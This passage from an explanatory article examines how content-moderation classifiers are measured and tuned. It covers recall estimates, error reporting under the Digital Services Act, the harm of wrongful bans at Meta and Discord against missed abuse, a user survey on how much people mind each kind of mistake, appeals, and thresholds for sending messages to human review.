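For example, the platform could split its 995,000 unflagged messages into the 45,000 with the highest scores and the other 950,000. Suppose reviewers find 20 abusive messages among 2,000 from the first group and one among 3,000 from the second. This implies about 450 misses in the first group and 317 in the second, so estimated recall is 2,000 / 2,767, or 72%. The estimate is sensitive to the second group's count. It would be 82% if reviewers had found no abusive messages there and 65% if they had found two.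 The method works best when most of the missed abuse has fairly high scores. It is least precise for abuse that receives low scores, such as hate expressed without hateful words.

Outsiders usually can't make these estimates from published figures. Meta, for example, reports prevalence as a share of views but removals as a number of posts, so dividing one by the other would not give recall.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

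The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish regular reports on how they moderate content. For automated tools, the reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The Act itself does not say how to calculate either.

Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should read "accuracy" as precision and recall, because ordinary accuracy is not very informative when violations are rare. Their legal reason is that the two measures correspond to rights the Act has to balance. A wrong flag on lawful speech interferes with freedom of expression, while a miss can leave someone exposed to discrimination. They also consider the cost of labelling, since the law protects companies' freedom to do business and an unnecessarily expensive requirement could be disproportionate.

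In the example of a million messages, the classifier wrongly flags 3,000 messages and misses 900 abusive ones. Each figure in the table correctly describes some aspect of its performance, but the figures differ widely because they are defined differently.

| Possible indicator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Accuracy | 996,100 / 1,000,000 | 99.6% |
| Share of all decisions that are wrong | 3,900 / 1,000,000 | 0.4% |
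| False positive rate | 3,000 / 997,100 | 0.3% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 3,000 / 5,000 | 60% |
| Miss rate | 900 / 2,900 | 31% |

A platform could report an error rate of 0.4% even though most of its flags were wrong and it missed almost a third of the abuse.

Platforms now submit their reports in a common format. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, they must state what proportion of decisions they made with full or partial automation and give accuracy indicators for their tools. The European Commission points out that people can now easily compare the number of moderation decisions across platforms. Error rates are harder to compare. If two platforms report the share of their automated removals that were wrong, the one with the lower rate may use a higher threshold and miss more abuse. Abuse may also be more prevalent there,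 which raises precision without any improvement in the classifier. A comparison would need each platform's recall, prevalence and rules, and a description of how reviewers chose and judged the sample.

The Act also created a public database in which platforms must give their reasons for each moderation decision that affects a user. It covers only content that platforms acted on, so researchers can't use it to count the abuse that platforms missed. To do that, they need random samples of everything people post, like the one behind HateDay. Tonneau and colleagues warn that platforms have been giving researchers less and less access to such data.

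## What a wrong flag costs and who should weigh it

Two classifiers with the same false positive rate can do very different amounts of harm, depending on what the platform does after a flag. An automatic ban, for example, can make someone lose years of photographs or a business.

### From a short delay to a criminal accusation

| What follows the flag | Cost to the person wrongly flagged | Who else loses | How far the platform can undo it |
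|---|---|---|---|
| A moderator reads the message, which stays up | Usually none | Moderators, who spend time on it | Nothing to undo |
| The platform holds the message or ranks it lower | Delay, fewer readers | People waiting for a reply | Mostly, if review is quick |
| Removal | The message, perhaps a strike against the account | Others in the conversation | Partly, as the conversation may be over |
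| Temporary suspension | Contact with others, playing time | Friends and teammates | It can't give the time back |
| Permanent ban | Contacts, stored photos, purchases, income | Customers and followers | Only if an appeal succeeds |
| Accusation of a crime | Reputation, possibly a police inquiry | Family and colleagues | Restoring the account may not clear the person's name |

Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta told her she had broken its fraud rules and that it had marked the accounts for deletion. It rejected her appeal a week later. Constantin recounts the case in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026), relying on New York Times reporting.

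Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her Meta accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken over the accounts. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until a newspaper intervened. If the hackers did post such material, the flag was correct and the mistake was punishing Rodney for it, which an outcome table that counts messages would not record as an error.

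Outsiders often can't tell whether a ban was a mistake. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts in September 2026. Meta closed her appeal within minutes and never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by the Canadian Press and CBC News.

Wrongly restricting a political campaign's account also harms voters, and restoring the account later doesn't make up for the days lost before an election. In autumn 2026, Meta's platforms restricted the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the No Kings protest coalition and a candidate for the US Senate in Florida. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time, as Wallace reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (2026).

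Discord, a chat service, wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts between May and July 2026. Its safety system compares uploaded images with known illegal material, and it matched harmless pictures containing grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventory screenshots. One user said a Minecraft screenshot led Discord to permanently suspend their account for child sexual abuse material (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*).

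Discord expects some false matches from this method. Normally the system pauses the upload until an employee checks the image. 楊 (2026), in *Discord出大包...AI誤判近萬人被封鎖 傳Minecraft截圖也不行*, reports Discord's explanation that one bug banned the account instead of pausing the upload, and another kept the ban in place even after an employee had cleared the image. About 8,200 accounts were affected at first and 200 more over one weekend, and Discord restored them all. A false match that should have caused a short delay instead led to a ban and an accusation of a serious crime. We can't infer from this case how often text classifiers make mistakes.

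Wrong flags also add up for people who write a lot. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. A player who writes 1,000 harmless messages then has a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag. If the game bans players after three flags instead of one, the risk of a wrongful ban falls to 8%. This protection is weaker for people whose ordinary way of speaking the classifier tends to mistake for abuse, such as speakers of some dialects, because their wrong flags are not independent and they could get three in an afternoon.

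### What missed abuse costs

*Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, a 2026 decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, describes a severe case of missed abuse. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review either image promptly. It banned the account only after the journalist's contacts at the company had twice passed her complaints to internal teams. The Board noted that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

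The journalist told the Board that the account holder had also stalked her offline, and that his posts led to many threats from others on several platforms. She took security measures that restricted her work and private life. Meta's delay may have harmed the account holder as well. The Board thought he might have had more chances to understand what he was doing wrong and change his behaviour if Meta had acted sooner.

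Missed abuse affects people beyond its targets. The Board cites a survey of women journalists in which 30% censored themselves because of online attacks and 20% withdrew from all online interaction. Their readers then lose reporting. These figures describe the effects of online attacks in general, so they don't measure the harm from one missed message.

Most missed messages in a game chat do far less damage than a missed death threat. A single insult may be forgotten within minutes, but a player who receives one every evening may stop playing. Others in the channel also read the insults, and some may leave or start to imitate them. The average harm from a miss therefore depends on which abuse the classifier misses, but recall gives a missed death threat and a missed mild insult equal weight.

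### How users rated the two mistakes

Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, tried to measure how much users mind each kind of mistake. They recruited 160 people, 24 for a pilot and 136 for the main study, and showed them 40 tweets on an invented platform called SocialNet. Eight tweets illustrated each of five outcomes: a correct flag, a harmless tweet left alone, a wrong flag, a miss, and an uncertain case that the system passed to a moderator. Participants said whether they agreed with each decision and how strongly.

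Half of the people in the main study used magnitude estimation, a method from perception research. They could answer with any positive number, and a decision they minded twice as much was supposed to get a number twice as large. They practised by estimating the lengths of lines. The researchers gave disagreement a minus sign and scaled each person's answers to between −100 and 100. They then took the median answer for each tweet and averaged the eight medians for each outcome. The other 68 people used an ordinary scale from 1 to 100.

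| Outcome | Magnitude estimation | 100-point scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless tweet left alone | 36.32 | 86.31 |
| Hateful tweet flagged | 18.15 | 77.00 |
| Tweet passed to a moderator | −4.82 | −16.37 |
| Harmless tweet flagged | −16.69 | −51.00 |
| Hateful tweet missed | −28.08 | −62.43 |

On both scales, participants objected more to missed hate speech than to wrong flags. But the paper's discussion contradicts these figures, claiming that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished. Lammerts had reported the same figures a year earlier in a master's thesis, *Value-Sensitive Rejection of Machine Learning Predictions for Hate Speech Detection* (Lammerts, 2022), and correctly concluded that participants found undetected hate speech worse.

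Going by the ratings of the mistakes alone, a miss was about 1.7 times as bad as a wrong flag. Under the macro F-measure, one miss lowers CamemBERT-M's score as much as 1.4 wrong flags. The two ratios are similar only by coincidence, because the macro F-measure's ratio would be the same whether flagged players lost their accounts or nothing happened to them.

The order reverses if the ratings of correct decisions also count. A wrong flag replaces a decision participants rated 36.32 with one they rated −16.69, a loss of 53.01. A miss replaces a decision rated 18.15 with one rated −28.08, a loss of 46.23. A wrong flag is then about 1.15 times as bad as a miss, though the two losses are almost equal on the 100-point scale.

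A threshold should normally depend on these differences, because a platform must either flag a message or leave it alone. But the participants rated how strongly they agreed with decisions, not how much they gained from them. Someone can fully agree that a platform should leave a harmless tweet alone, yet gain little when it does. The survey therefore doesn't show which mistake users think is worse overall.

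The survey also provides little evidence about bans, because SocialNet only moved flagged tweets further down the feed, where people could still find them. Participants judged its decisions as readers and did not have to imagine losing an account or being the target of the hate. The survey also used different tweets for each outcome. One missed tweet was about wanting to rape a woman, while one wrongly flagged tweet asked how far you can go down the rabbit hole. Participants may have reacted to what the tweets said as much as to the kind of mistake.

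Only 68 people used each scale. Lammerts reports that almost all were between 20 and 30 years old and that most lived in South Africa or Poland. They agreed closely about misses (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less about wrong flags (0.39).

### Which mistake is worse

The best argument for giving priority to missed abuse is that the target has done nothing to invite the harm and often can't avoid it, while many wrong flags are easy to correct. The author of a harmless message loses very little if a platform hides it for ten minutes, but the target of a threat may have to change how she lives if the platform leaves it up. Abuse can also silence people, so removing it may protect more speech than it suppresses.

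The opposing argument starts from the fact that when a platform wrongly bans someone, the platform itself inflicts the punishment, often based on an accusation that the person can't answer. Lammerts and colleagues mention a similar principle from criminal law, the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that wrongly flagging a message is ten times as bad as missing an abusive one, a platform would flag a message only if it had more than a 91% chance of being abusive.

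There is also a practical reason to worry more about wrong bans than misses. The target or a bystander can report a missed message, but a wrongly banned person depends on the appeal process. If moderators answer reports quickly and appeals don't work, it makes sense to tune a classifier to miss more abuse in exchange for fewer wrong bans. The bullseye case shows the opposite problem, where reporting failed and the threats stayed up.

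The first argument is strongest when the platform hides a message, and the second when it closes an account. A single ratio of the harm from a wrong flag to the harm from a miss can't be right for both actions, and researchers who publish one F-measure can't know which action a platform will take in response to a flag.

### Meta's claim of fewer mistakes

Meta has been replacing human reviewers with large language models. The models had already taken over half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. In July 2026, a Meta spokesman said the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations.

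The 13% comes from Meta's internal tests. The Financial Times also reported criticism from inside the company that the rollout was too fast, that the models had blocked or hidden harmless content, and that there were too few measures of their performance. Meta rejects this criticism.

Even if the mistake rate did fall by 13%, the total number of mistakes would rise if the system made over 15% more decisions. The 13% is also an average, and the change can differ widely between kinds of content. MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* reports Meta's claim that its AI reduced the rate of mistakes by over 60% for adult sexual solicitation. If both figures are right, some other categories must have improved by less than 13% or gotten worse. Meta has not said how much the mistake rate changed for account bans.

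The spokesman added that Meta's older tools had made all five bans the New York Times asked about. If so, those cases are not evidence against the new models. They are also not a random sample, because reporters look for striking cases. More than 60,000 people signed a petition for human review of appeals, but 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026) notes that the group behind it offers account-recovery services, so it has an interest in the issue. The petition is good evidence that many people are unhappy with the process, but it doesn't show what share of bans were wrong.

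Meta's published error figures don't give that share either, because they cover pieces of content rather than accounts. Meta found that roughly one in ten of its removals in the third quarter of 2025 were wrong. *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the number of wrong removals at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or over half a million a day combined. In the following quarter, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called a very brief period.

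### What appeals can show

Platforms often publish how many decisions they reversed on appeal. This figure depends heavily on who appeals, so it is not a reliable measure of the error rate.

In the earlier example, a platform flags 5,000 messages, 3,000 of them harmless. If 10% of the people wrongly flagged appeal, and 2% of those correctly flagged, the platform receives 340 appeals. Reviewers who decide every appeal correctly would reverse 300, or 88%, although only 60% of the flags were wrong. If 30% of the people correctly flagged appealed instead, the platform would receive 900 appeals and reverse 33% of them, even though the classifier had made the same mistakes.

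Dividing reversals by all flags gives 6% in this example, a tenth of the true share, because most people who were wrongly flagged never appealed. They may not have known about the flag, or may have thought the message wasn't worth appealing over. People who lose a business have a much stronger reason to appeal, so reversal figures probably cover severe sanctions better than minor ones.

A low reversal rate can also mean that the appeal process is poor. If the platform reruns the same classifier on the same message, it will get the same answer and reverse nothing. Many of the more than 750 public comments that the Oversight Board received came from people who had lost accounts and did not understand why. Some said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, and many said that it had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation content. The comments can't be used to estimate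 an error rate, but the Board took the speed of the rejections seriously. It advises platforms to let people explain their appeals in writing and to prioritize human review in borderline cases.

The number of flags reversed on appeal gives a minimum for the number of mistakes, provided the reviewers were right to reverse them. A sudden rise in reversals can also reveal a new fault, for example if many users successfully appeal flags on pictures of chessboards. To estimate how many flags are wrong, a platform still has to review a random sample of all flags, including those that nobody appealed.

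### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a platform that acts against someone to tell them what it did, the facts it relied on, the law or rule it applied, whether it used automated tools, and how they can challenge the decision. This covers closed accounts, removed posts, and less visible actions such as ranking a post lower.

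Article 20 gives people at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, which can't be fully automated. A person who reported abuse can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the right protects people harmed by misses as well as by wrong flags. Under Article 21, anyone still dissatisfied can take the dispute to an independent certified body. Its decisions don't bind the platform, but the person can also go to court.

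The Hansons run their business from Portugal, where these rights apply. Meta told Camille Hanson that she could not request another review, and Constantin describes the rejection of her appeal as automated. If no staff member took part in that decision, it is hard to reconcile with Article 20. Meta had said in March 2026 that people would keep a role in its most complex and consequential decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

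Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints and outside dispute settlement, though they still have to give reasons. The operator of a small online game could therefore ban a player, explain the ban and offer no appeal. The Act also requires larger platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. These figures are useful for tracking a platform over time, as long as the same kinds of people keep appealing.

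### Lighter actions at lower confidence

A platform has options between doing nothing and banning the sender, so it can reserve its harshest actions for the messages most likely to be abusive. The table uses invented costs to show how this works.

| Action | Harm prevented if the message is abusive | Harm done if it is harmless | Best when the chance of abuse is |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | Below 14% |
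| Hide behind a warning | 6 | 1 | 14–60% |
| Remove | 8 | 4 | 60–95% |
| Remove and suspend the sender | 10 | 40 | Above 95% |

Each boundary comes from applying the cost rule to the difference between two neighbouring actions. Removing a message instead of hiding it prevents 2 more units of harm if the message is abusive and causes 3 more if it is harmless, so removal is better when the chance of abuse is above 3 / (3 + 2), or 60%. Suspension prevents only a little more harm than removal but does ten times as much harm to an innocent person, so it needs much stronger evidence.

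Instagram has a large gap in its penalties. According to the Oversight Board, Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Its only penalty before a permanent ban is to block live broadcasting, a feature available to users with more than 1,000 followers. Meta had imposed this restriction ten times on the account that threatened the journalist, seven times for 30 days, and the owner could still post images throughout. The Board suggests stopping people from posting for a set period instead.

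Lighter penalties have their own risks. The Board still agreed that a permanent ban was right in this case, because a short suspension would have left the journalist in danger. Small harms also add up. If SpaceOrigin used CamemBERT-M to put messages behind a warning, it would hide about one harmless message in eight, which would make the chat tiresome for everyone. People may not notice some light penalties, such as a lower ranking, and so never challenge them.

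### When to pass a message to a person

Lammerts and colleagues also used their survey to decide when a classifier should hand a message to a moderator. In the simplest version of their rule, the platform accepts the classifier's decision if its expected value is above zero:

minimum confidence = *g* / (*g* + 1)

Here *g* is the cost of a mistake divided by the value of a correct decision. For flags, *g* is 16.69 / 18.15, or 0.92, so the minimum confidence is 48%. For decisions to leave a message alone, the minimum is 44%. A classifier that chooses the more likely of two classes is always at least 50% confident, so it would never hand over a message. In the researchers' tests, accepting all or nearly all decisions gave the highest total value.

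The researchers thought preventing mistakes mattered more than rewarding correct decisions, so they repeated the calculation with the value of correct decisions set to zero. Handing a decision to a moderator then carries a penalty of 4.82, and a wrong flag carries a penalty of 16.69. A flag is worth accepting if the chance of a mistake times 16.69 is below 4.82, which requires at least 71% confidence. Leaving a message alone requires at least 83% confidence. Moderators would therefore read messages with between a 17% and a 71% chance of being hateful.

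The researchers used a single confidence threshold for both decisions and tested three classifiers on tweets from the Waseem and Hovy collection, which they had also used for training. The best thresholds were between 79% and 83%. The classifiers passed 20–32% of the tweets to people, and their accuracy on the rest rose from about 85% to 92–93%. On tweets from a different collection, the best thresholds sent at least 98% to people, so the classifiers saved almost no work.

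Human review also causes some harm. Moderators have to read the abuse, and Lammerts and colleagues acknowledge that their survey left this harm out. While a message waits for review, the delay harms its author if the platform hides the message and its target if the platform leaves it visible. Review also corrects a wrong flag only if the reviewer's decision takes effect. Discord's employees cleared users whose accounts stayed banned because of a bug.

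Platforms can save reviewers' time by using models to clear harmless messages instead of flagging abusive ones. Meta uses language models to remove posts from the review queue when it is confident that they break no rules, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Reviewers will miss an abusive post if a model wrongly clears it, so platforms should also check a random sample of cleared posts.

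### Limits on wrong flags and who sets them

A platform can set a maximum false positive rate for each action and then catch as much abuse as it can within that limit, rather than assigning a weight to each mistake. It might allow one wrong warning per 1,000 harmless messages but only one wrong suspension per 100,000. On a log the size of SpaceOrigin's, that would mean about 4,000 wrong warnings and 40 wrong suspensions. People can understand and argue about these numbers more easily than the weights implicit in an F-measure.

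A limit of this kind protects people who write harmless messages, but it doesn't guarantee that most suspensions are deserved. If the classifier correctly suspended only ten players while making the 40 mistakes, 80% of the suspensions would be wrong. The platform therefore needs a minimum precision for severe actions as well. It should also check the limits separately for dialects and groups that the classifier is likely to misjudge, because a low average can hide a high rate in a small group. To be reasonably sure that the rate of wrong suspensions for one group is below one in 100,000 harmless messages, a platform would have to check about 300,000 of the group's harmless messages and find no wrong suspensions. That is impractical for most groups, which is a good reason to have a person confirm every suspension.

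At present, whoever tunes the classifier often chooses these limits. Engineers can measure how many wrong suspensions a threshold would cause, but they have no special knowledge of how many are acceptable. Managers see the cost of moderators more directly than the harm of a lost account. Surveys of ordinary users mostly reach people who have been neither targeted by abuse nor banned for it. Targets of abuse and banned users should both have a say, because they bear most of the harm and are likely to disagree. Under the Digital Services Act, the platform makes the choice, but it must act proportionately and consider the rights of everyone involved. If the platform published its limits for each action, users could challenge them before losing an account or receiving a threat.
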